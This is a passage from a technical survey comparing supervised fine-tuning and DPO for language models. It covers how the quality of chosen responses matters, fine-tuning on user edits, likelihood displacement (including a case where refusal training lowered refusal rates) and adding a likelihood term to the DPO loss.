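The computing time required is moderate. According to *SPACE*, a round with 50,000 demonstrations took 0.83 hours of sampling and 3.2 hours of training on eight H100 processors. Using three samples per demonstration raised the total from about 4 hours to 11.3. It also raised the average score by 1.1 points in the first round, but this gain had disappeared by the third. Generating new samples seems to be a better use of the time than training for more epochs on old ones, since both *SPACE* and Chen and colleagues found that extra epochs in the first round could not match the result of a second round.

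The demonstrations also have to be better than what the model already writes. If they are worse, SFT pulls the model down towards their level, and SPIN with a small $\beta$ can push it lower still. A developer can check this before running SPIN by comparing a few hundred demonstrations with samples from the SFT model. If the demonstrations are clearly better, one or two rounds of SPIN are a reasonable trial. The developer should stop if the log-probability of held-out demonstrations starts to fall without the responses improving.

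## Likelihood training on chosen responses compared with DPO

A developer with preference pairs can discard the rejected responses and run SFT on the chosen ones, or keep both and run DPO. SFT takes less compute because it processes one response per prompt instead of two and needs no reference model. Published results differ on whether SFT performs worse than DPO. In some comparisons, the two methods perform equally well. In others, SFT makes the model worse while DPO improves it, and in at least one, DPO makes the model worse.

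### The 2023 baselines

Rafailov and colleagues included SFT on chosen responses as a baseline, which they called Preferred-FT. In their summarisation test, they started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The preference pairs came from a different but similarly trained model. GPT-4 then compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons, and PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, won 57%. Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the starting model.

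This is roughly what one would expect from the data. If a chosen summary is the better of two from a model much like the one in training, it is only slightly better on average than what the model already writes. In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, ideal SFT on the winners of sampled pairs would produce a model whose responses raters prefer to the old model's in 55% of comparisons. With ideal DPO at $\beta=0.1$, the figure would be about 65%.

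In the dialogue test, Preferred-FT, which fine-tuned the pretrained Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses, was both a baseline and the source of DPO's starting point and reference model. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with the chosen responses in the test set. A model that imitated those responses perfectly would win half the time. Among the methods that needed only moderate compute, only DPO improved on the chosen responses.

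These models were small by later standards, and GPT-4 was the main judge. In a check on DPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%).

### Varying the chosen and rejected responses separately

Pan and colleagues asked whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into tiers called best, high, medium, low and worst. They ran DPO with different combinations of tiers, starting from the Tülu 3 SFT model, which scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2. These are the results with the 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback.

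| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Mean reward score, chosen | Mean reward score, rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6 |

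Improving the chosen responses by 4.0 points on the reward model's scale raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while making the rejected responses 5.3 points worse raised it by only 2.9.

However, a better chosen response also widens the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the first four rows mix two changes. Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate them. With the gap held at about 3.5, raising the average chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0. With a gap of about 1.4, raising the average chosen score from −6.59 to −3.56 increased it from 21.3 to 28.4. Changing only the gap, with identical chosen responses, had a much smaller effect. Widening it from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8.

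If DPO's gains come mostly from the chosen responses, SFT on those responses alone should also do well, and on AlpacaEval 2 it did. SFT on the best tier scored 35.8, inside the range of the four DPO runs that used the same chosen responses. SFT compared less well on the other benchmarks. On IFEval it scored 74.1, just below the starting model's 74.3, while the four DPO runs scored 76.0 to 77.4. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, SFT scored 57.1 and DPO scored 58.6 to 62.2. The rejected responses therefore seem to have helped, though far less than the chosen ones.

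The source of the rejected responses may matter more than their quality. For 10% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model and paired the best one with the existing chosen response, using whichever scored higher as the new chosen response. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger gain than from any change of rejected tier. Some of these pairs also had better chosen responses, which may explain part of the gain. With medium-tier chosen responses, the same change raised the score by only one point, from the 26.7 in the table to 27.7.

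Pan and colleagues' design is otherwise careful, but they ran SFT only on the best tier. Running SFT on the low tier and comparing the result with DPO's 25.8 would have shown whether mediocre chosen responses hurt SFT more than DPO.

### Chosen responses no better than the model's own

Pan and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect DPO to produce a model much better than the chosen responses it is trained on. But Geng and colleagues found that DPO slightly improved Llama models even when the chosen responses were worse than the models' own, while SFT on those responses made the models much worse.

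They also ran a more controlled version, in which the chosen responses were by construction exactly as good as the model's own. For 50,000 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses and the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. They then trained the larger model on its own output.

| Training | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own responses | 62.7 |
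| DPO, its own responses preferred to the weaker model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the weaker model's responses preferred to its own | 63.2 |

A gain of 0.4 points is small enough to be noise, but swapping the labels turned it into a loss of 0.7. This suggests that the gain depended on which response was labelled as preferred and was not just a general effect of DPO training.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the underlying problem with a case in which chosen responses score about 8 out of 10, rejected ones 6, and the model's own responses 9. Raising the probability of the chosen responses may then make the model worse. DPO sometimes raises that probability, so it shares this risk with SFT. The case is realistic, since the paper estimates that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the winning responses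 in UltraFeedback.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a pair of losses, one that raises the probability of the chosen response and one that lowers it, so that a developer can pick the one that suits the data. The second is to create the chosen response by having a stronger model revise an answer from the model being trained. The revision should be better than the original and differ from it in fewer irrelevant ways than a fresh answer would. In their data, an original and its revision shared 43% of their tokens on average, compared with 24% when the stronger model wrote a fresh answer.

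### One record with three uses

People who use writing assistants routinely edit the responses for their own purposes. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study how to fine-tune models on these edits in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. Each record contains a prompt $x$, the model's response $y$ and the user's edited version $y'$. The edited version can serve as a demonstration for SFT, or as the chosen response in a preference pair with the original as the rejected one. Reinforcement learning could also minimise the number of changes users make. They analyse all three uses but run experiments on only the first two.

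The analysis takes $c(x,y)$ to be the expected cost of editing a response. The target $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the usual KL-penalised goal, with $-c$ as the reward. A policy's suboptimality is the amount by which its penalised cost exceeds that of $\pi^*$. If $h(y'\mid x,y)$ is the probability that a user turns $y$ into $y'$, the main assumption is

$$\frac{h(y'\mid x,y)}{h(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

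Users may make a response worse, but they make the opposite change more often, in proportion to how much more probable the better response is under $\pi^*$. The paper also assumes that users turn any response they receive into the single best one with probability at least $\gamma$. The model must also be able to represent both $\pi^*$ and the distribution of edited responses.

Under these assumptions, even unlimited data would not bring SFT to $\pi^*$. It would bring the model to the distribution of edited responses, and one round of editing may leave a good deal unfixed. Misra and colleagues prove that a round of editing closes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the distance to $\pi^*$. Leaving out constants, their bound for SFT amounts to

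$$\text{suboptimality of SFT}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}}+(1-\gamma)\,D.$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $D$ is the average total variation between the reference model and $\pi^*$, and $L$ grows with the logarithm of the number of policies under consideration. The first term shrinks with more data and the second doesn't. (The full theorem also allows a version of the second term with the square root of $D$, whichever is smaller.)

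For DPO, the paper adds two assumptions. The margins must stay below some limit $V$, and the data must cover the responses that other policies would give. A coefficient $C$ measures coverage and is larger when coverage is worse. The bound is then

$$\text{suboptimality of DPO}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\beta\,\sigma'(-V)}\sqrt{\frac{C\,L}{n}},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the derivative of the logistic function. This has no floor, so enough data would bring DPO all the way to $\pi^*$. But the multiplier can be large. With $\beta=1$ and $C=1$, it is about 9.5 when $V=2$ and about 150 when $V=5$.

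The SFT bound is therefore the smaller one when

$$(1-\gamma)\,D\;<\;\left(\frac{\sqrt C}{\beta\,\sigma'(-V)}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}}.$$

This favours SFT when users fix responses thoroughly, the model is already close to what they want, or records are few. It favours DPO when users make partial fixes and many records cover the alternatives well.

Suppose that users of the three-response model replace a response with a fresh draw from $\pi^*$ some of the time and otherwise keep it, which satisfies the main assumption. With the same rewards as before and $\beta=1$, $\pi^*$ is about (0.784, 0.173, 0.042). Ideal SFT reaches (0.756, 0.186, 0.058) if users replace 90% of responses, but only (0.557, 0.275, 0.168) if they replace 20%. The remaining distance to $\pi^*$ is eight times smaller at 90%. The bounds differ less, because $\gamma$ counts only edits that end at A, the best response. At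 90%, $\gamma$ is about 0.71, compared with 0.16 at 20%, which makes the floor $(1-\gamma)D$ about 2.9 times lower. DPO would therefore need about eight times as many records at 90% as at 20% before its bound fell below that of SFT.

The bounds show what each method depends on, but they don't predict performance, because both are upper limits and a method with a higher limit can still do better. For free text, $\gamma$ is the probability that a user arrives at one exact string, which is close to zero, so the SFT bound guarantees hardly any progress. Misra and colleagues also write that DPO can need far fewer records than SFT when coverage is good. Their formulas support this only where the SFT floor is too high for the desired accuracy, because $C$ can't be less than 1 if the reference model is among the policies considered, and the multiplier is then at least $4/\beta$.

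There is also an error in the step that connects edits to DPO. The main assumption implies that the probability of finding $y'$ as the edited version, rather than $y$, is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right),$$

but the paper leaves out the division by $\beta$. With the division restored, DPO reaches $\pi^*$ only if $\beta=1$. With a smaller $\beta$ it overshoots, as in the earlier case of rejected responses from a frozen model.

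Records in which the user changed nothing are evidence that the response was good. SFT learns from these records, but DPO learns nothing from them because the two responses in the pair are identical and the margin is always zero.

### What happened with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested the methods on summaries and emails, using the language model Qwen 3 32B to simulate users. The simulated users had hidden preferences that depended on the type of article, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. Strong users edited a response to satisfy every preference, while weak users addressed only some of them each time. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, and strong users then edited its responses to 200 new prompts. The table shows the average edit cost over three runs, where lower is better.

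| Task and users in training | No training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, strong users | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Summaries, weak users | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Emails, strong users | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Emails, weak users | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

SFT did better with strong users than with weak ones on both tasks, as the theory predicts. DPO's result on emails was almost the same with either kind of user, which also fits the theory, since $\gamma$ does not appear in the DPO bound.

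On summaries, though, DPO with strong users was worse than no training at all. The theory gives no reason for DPO to suffer when users edit more thoroughly. One possibility is that the preferred summaries were so different from the model's own that the margins had to become very large, which is where the DPO bound is weakest. The researchers also found that their DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. They trimmed repetitive output from every method before scoring it, so the table may understate the problem. (A sum of the two losses brought the cost in this case down to 0.21.)

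DPO's advantage with weak users is convincing only for emails. On summaries, the SFT runs varied widely, with a reported spread of 0.19, and SFT was very slightly ahead, at 0.77 against 0.78, when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the user at test time. Using this model as the user did not change the order of SFT and DPO in the other three comparisons.

### A small classifier and a driving model

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label was the rejected one. SFT reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. These are single runs, so the differences may be noise.

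A near tie is mathematically expected here. Feng and Yang used a version of DPO with no reference model in the loss. With only two possible answers, this version at $\beta=1$ is the same as SFT. They used $\beta=0.2$, which changes the model's confidence but not the answer it favours. If 60% of similar question pairs have the label "yes", ideal SFT gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and ideal DPO gives it 0.88, so both answer "yes". The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks with open-ended responses.

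Feng and Yang also had a model continue Shakespeare sonnets from their first three lines. The chosen responses were Shakespeare's own lines, and the rejected ones came from the model. DPO after SFT added at most 0.28 points to a text-overlap score of about 41.5, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. Neither method was likely to learn much more from 131 training poems.

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a self-driving car's path as a sequence of tokens, so both losses apply just as they do to text. Imitation learning, another name for SFT, trained on the path that human raters scored highest in each of 2,037 scenes. For DPO, the model proposed 12 paths per scene and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the best, which gave 11 preference pairs per scene. The test score came from human ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

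| Training | Rating score | Average error in metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| DPO only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation only | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and DPO | 8.16 | 2.88 |

Imitation clearly beat DPO, but the two methods used different data. The paths that Gemini picked scored 7.30 on average, barely above the 7.23 for the paths to which the model assigned the highest probability, whereas the imitation targets were the paths that people had rated best. In a closer comparison, Xu and colleagues combined imitation with DPO on human-ranked paths, which raised the rating from 7.84 to 8.01. The lower-ranked paths therefore seem to contain information that the best path alone does not, as the rejected responses did in Pan and colleagues' work.

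### Chosen responses relative to the current model

Most of these results make sense once one compares the chosen responses with what the model already writes. For example, if responses A, B and C have quality scores of 1, 0 and −1, a strong model that produces them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an average quality of 0.6. Chosen responses from a weaker source, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, average 0.3, and rejected responses from an even weaker source, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, average −0.3.

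Ideal SFT copies the chosen source, so the model's average quality falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Ideal DPO with $\beta=1$ multiplies the model's probabilities by the ratio of the two sources, which gives about (0.88, 0.10, 0.02) and an average of 0.86. If the model had started out as weak as the rejected source, both methods would have raised its average quality from −0.3 to 0.3.

More generally, if $u(y)$ is the quality of a response and each method takes a small step towards its optimum on a logarithmic scale, average quality changes at a rate proportional to

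$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\!\left(u,\;\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi}\right)\ \text{for SFT},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\!\left(u,\;\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}\right)\ \text{for DPO},$$

where $\pi$ is the starting policy, which is also the reference model, and $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are independent sources of chosen and rejected responses. SFT helps if the better responses are the ones that the chosen source gives more often than the model does. For DPO, the comparison is with the rejected source, so the model's own level matters much less.

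UltraFeedback gives the clearest evidence for this explanation, because its responses are better than one model's own and worse than another's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 24.9 on AlpacaEval 2. SFT on the filtered, weaker chosen responses from UltraFeedback cut this to 8.9, while DPO raised it to 26.3. The Tülu 3 SFT model started at 12.7, and SFT on the best responses to UltraFeedback prompts raised it to 35.8. The two sets of responses differed, because Pan and colleagues drew on additional sources and kept the best of five. Still, whether a preference dataset is good enough for SFT depends on the model being trained.

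The explanation also fits the 2023 summaries, where the chosen responses were probably only a little better than the model's own and SFT achieved little. It also fits the driving study, where imitation had much better targets than DPO. It doesn't bear on the paraphrase task, where the two losses are nearly the same.

The results on emails are harder to explain. The edited emails were better than the model's own, and strong users fixed everything on their list, so SFT should have done well. It did improve the model, but DPO improved it about twice as much. The explanation also doesn't account for the harm DPO did on summaries. Comparing the training responses with the current model's own seems to predict well whether SFT will hurt, but not which method will do better when both have good data.

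Studies of DPO also disagree about how much the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses matters. Geng and colleagues report that the gap mostly determines the result once the chosen responses are not much worse than the model's own. Pan and colleagues found that it hardly mattered. Both started from the same Tülu 3 model. Geng and colleagues matched the published Tülu 3 model's results using chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The choice of benchmark may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues saw their large effects on AlpacaEval 2, but improving the chosen responses from the low tier to the best tier raised the GSM8K score only from 79.3 to 80.4. Geng and colleagues relied on an average over 11 benchmarks.

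### Choosing a method and checking the choice

A developer can settle most of the question before training:

1. Take about 300 prompts from the preference data and sample a response to each from the current model. Have the people or the judge model that will evaluate the final result compare these with the chosen responses, without knowing which is which.
2. If the chosen responses lose or roughly tie, don't run SFT on them. Run DPO, provided that they reliably beat the rejected responses and that the difference is one the model should learn. With 300 comparisons, a win rate between about 44% and 56% counts as a tie.
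3. If the chosen responses clearly win, run SFT on them first. Then try DPO from the resulting model, and keep it only if it beats SFT alone in the same kind of comparison.
4. If each prompt has only two possible answers, run SFT, because DPO has little to add.

When the chosen responses win on some kinds of prompt and lose on others, it makes sense to apply the test to each kind separately and run SFT only on the kinds where they win.

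When the chosen responses are too weak, SFT still lowers the loss on held-out chosen responses, but the model's own samples start to lose to the starting model's. The training loss therefore can't show that SFT was the wrong choice. SFT also stops helping once the model's samples win about half of their comparisons with the chosen responses, because copying those responses more closely can't make the model better than they are.

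A low DPO loss does not show that a model's responses are good, since the model may mostly give responses that no rater has seen. In an example from *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), the DPO loss is zero even though such a response has a probability of 0.8. Developers should therefore track the log-probability of held-out chosen responses during DPO and read samples whenever it falls. A fall is harmless if the samples are improving, but repetition or sudden growth in length is a reason to stop.

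Swapping the preference labels, as Geng and colleagues did, is a good final check on DPO. If training on the reversed pairs improves benchmark scores as much as training on the correct ones, the gain did not come from the preferences.

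## Adding a likelihood term on the chosen response

During DPO training, the probability of the chosen responses often falls even as the margin grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, defining it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the training data while the preference loss goes down. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test data.

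When DPO lowers the probability of the chosen responses, a common remedy is to combine the DPO loss with an SFT loss on those responses. How much this helps depends on why their probability fell and which responses became more likely instead.

### Why a chosen response loses probability

In the three-response example, where every response has its own logit, DPO on a single pair can't cause a fall. A small step raises A's logit by some amount $s$ and lowers B's by the same amount, so

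$$\Delta\log\pi_A\approx s\,(1-\pi_A+\pi_B),$$

which is positive unless A already has all the probability. The same would be true of text if every position had its own logits. The step would cancel wherever the two responses share their preceding and current tokens, and from there on it would only push the chosen response's tokens up. The fall must therefore come from other pairs or from parameters that different responses share.

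The other pairs that include a response matter because it can win one comparison and lose the next. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the current policy implies. If a response wins 60% of its comparisons but the policy implies 80%, the step lowers its probability.

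Shared parameters can cause a fall even with a single pair. A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and each token $z$ in its vocabulary has an output vector $W_z$. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. For responses of one token each, Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of the chosen token changes at a rate proportional to

$$\Big\langle W_{w}-\sum_z\pi_zW_z,\;W_{w}-W_{l}\Big\rangle+(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,\|h\|^2,$$

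where $w$ and $l$ stand for the chosen and rejected tokens. The second term comes from training the output vectors. It contains the same factor as before and is never negative. The first term comes from the change in the hidden embedding, and it can be negative.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "No", "Never" and "Yes", with output vectors (2, 1), (3, 0) and (−2, 1), and the hidden embedding is (0.5, 3). The logits are 4, 1.5 and 2, which gives "No" a probability of 0.82, "Never" 0.07 and "Yes" 0.11. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their vectors, (−1, 1). "Never" is the more negative of the two answers, so this direction leads towards "Yes". After a move of half that difference, the logits are 3.5, 0 and 3.5. The log-ratio of "No" to "Never" has improved from 2.5 to 3.5, but "No" has dropped to 0.49 and "Yes" has risen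 to 0.49. (The example keeps the output vectors fixed. Training them as well would offset part of the fall.)

### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. In each prompt, they gave the model a statement and asked whether it agreed, and the answer was a single token. They ran SFT on the preferred answers, then DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

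| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
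| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall in the table is harmless. Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but the probability went to the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. In the harmful cases, the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

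Each run used one prompt and one-token answers, which rules out some simpler explanations, such as long responses or conflicting pairs. Models without prior SFT behaved similarly.

### When refusal training reduces refusals

The same thing can happen with whole responses, sometimes with serious consequences. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between responses with the same label.

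The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. The training data was meant only to encourage refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from the theory, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ be the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen and the rejected response. The score is

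$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^w_k,\;\sum_k h^l_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2.$$

A high score means that lowering the likelihood of the rejected response also lowers the likelihood of the chosen response, by more than the direct upward push on the chosen response can offset. The score simplifies the exact expression by setting the coefficient of every product of embeddings to one. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

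The simplification works well. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each group with a different score. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a measure suggested earlier, did not predict the falls.

For the refusal data, the researchers normalised the scores for response length, because otherwise pairs with a long rejected response tend to score high. DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term to DPO on the full data also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more. However, filtering required discarding most of the data. It still worked when the researchers kept 15% of the pairs, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more. Pairs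 of two refusals or two non-refusals mostly had high scores, so a developer with this kind of data could begin by removing those.

### Telling harmless falls from harmful ones

Ideal training can lower the average log-probability of the chosen responses. In the three-response example with labelled pairs from the reference model, B and C make up about 35% of the chosen responses, but the ideal policy for $\beta=0.1$ gives A almost all the probability. The average log-probability of the chosen responses therefore falls by 3.8, even though the model gives the best answer nearly every time.

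*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. The argument is valid if the chosen responses follow the reference model's own distribution, which is roughly the case after thorough SFT on them. Their average change in log-probability is then

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

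which is negative for every policy except the reference model. But "inevitably" is too strong in general, since Razin and colleagues found groups of pairs for which the log-probability rose.

By itself, then, a fall doesn't show that training is going wrong. Besides reading samples, a developer should record:

- the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately;
- the same figures per token, along with the tokens that fell most;
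- the rate of the behaviour that the preferences are meant to change, such as refusal, in fresh samples from the model.

The per-token figures are useful because a large fall in the probability of the whole response may come from only a few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply.

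It is also useful to check the probability of chosen responses early in training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% became less probable in every later epoch too.

### What the extra term does to the gradient

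With a weight $\lambda$ on the likelihood term, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w).$$

Both terms use the same chosen responses here, although a developer can also apply the likelihood term to separate demonstrations or to written explanations. Writing $w=\sigma(-m_\theta)$ for the DPO weight of a pair, the training step follows

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=(\beta w+\lambda)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

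The likelihood term strengthens only what *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) calls the positive-learning part of the DPO gradient, and the resulting imbalance grows during training because $w$ shrinks while $\lambda$ stays fixed. These are the two weights for $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.03$:

| Margin | Weight on the chosen response | Weight on the rejected response | Ratio |
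|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 17.7 |

Once the model orders a pair well, the DPO term contributes little to the gradient, so training on that pair is almost pure SFT on the chosen response. With DPO alone, the pair would have little further effect on the model.

The term does not guarantee that the chosen response gains probability. Razin and colleagues prove that it adds $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$ to the rate at which the chosen log-probability changes, where $g_w$ is the gradient of that log-probability. With $g_l$ for the rejected response, it follows that training on a single pair raises the chosen response only if

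$$\lambda>\beta w\left(\frac{\langle g_w,g_l\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2}-1\right).$$

If the inner product is 1.5 times $\|g_w\|^2$, then with $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of zero, $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.025. Pairs with very similar responses or a much longer rejected response may need a larger $\lambda$. The threshold falls as $w$ shrinks, so with a small $\lambda$ the likelihood of the chosen response may fall at first and recover later.

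The term also changes the optimal policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", the reference model gives each half of the time, and raters choose "yes" in 90% of comparisons. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO optimum almost always gives "yes", with log-odds of about 22, while SFT on the chosen answers gives "yes" 90% of the time. Adding the likelihood term with $\lambda=0.03$ lowers the log-odds only to 19. With $\lambda=1$, the optimum gives "yes" 93% of the time, which is close to plain SFT.

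### Comparing coefficients across papers

Published values of $\lambda$ are easy to misread because some developers sum the log-probability over the response's tokens and others average it. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of tokens. For a 300-token response, a developer who copied a coefficient of 1 from code that averages into code that sums would make the term 300 times stronger than intended.

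*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) averages the term over tokens. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) does the same for mathematics and coding but uses a sum for chat models. Yuan and colleagues write their term as a sum but report that, weighted by $\lambda=0.5$, it was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so their SFT loss must have been about 1.4, which is normal for a per-token average but far too small for a sum over a whole response.

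| Experiment | Reported coefficient | Equivalent on a sum, for 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, reasoning | 1 per token | 0.0033 |
| Liu and colleagues, chat | 0.005 on the sum | 0.005 at most |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics and coding | 0.2 per token | 0.0007 |
| Yuan and colleagues, chat | 0.03, apparently per token | 0.0001 |

The entry for chat models is marked "at most" because the formula of Liu and colleagues also multiplies the coefficient by $\beta$. Meta's developers also reported a likelihood term with a coefficient of 0.2 for Llama 3.

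At $\beta=0.1$, DPO starts with a weight of 0.05 on the gradient of each response's log-likelihood. Because the added likelihood term is averaged over tokens, even the coefficient of 1 used by Pang and colleagues initially adds only about 7% to the upward push on a 300-token chosen response. Averaging also gives each token of a short response more weight than each token of a long one.

DPO-Positive, a variant that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts the correction inside the logistic function. It gives the chosen response extra weight only while its probability is below the reference model's:

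$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)+c\,\min\{0,\hat r_\theta(y_w)\}\big),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses are −2 and −5. For DPO, the margin is 3 and the weight is 0.05, so training nearly ignores the pair even though the chosen response has lost probability. With $c=1$, the quantity inside the logistic function is only 1. The weight rises to 0.27, and the push on the chosen response is twice that on the rejected one.

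DPO-Positive's extra term stops raising the chosen response's probability once it returns to its original value, whereas an SFT term would keep raising it. DPO-Positive is therefore closer to setting a minimum probability for the chosen responses than to imitating them. In principle, this makes it attractive when those responses are acceptable but no better than the model's own.

### Evidence from reasoning problems

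Pang and colleagues report the strongest result in favour of the term. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat and sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They used solutions that reached the right answer as chosen responses and the rest as rejected ones. They repeated this, with minor changes, for multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and competition mathematics (MATH). The table gives the percentage of correct test answers after one round of training.

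| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, training with the combined loss scored much higher than training with either term alone. Running SFT first and DPO afterwards did not have the same effect, so the likelihood term has to be present during preference training. Three further rounds of training, each with new samples from the latest model, raised the score to 81.6%.

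The log-probabilities suggest how the two losses complement each other. SFT on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much, presumably because the two share so much text. DPO widened the gap between them but lowered the probability of the correct solutions. The combined loss raised the probability of correct solutions and lowered that of incorrect ones.

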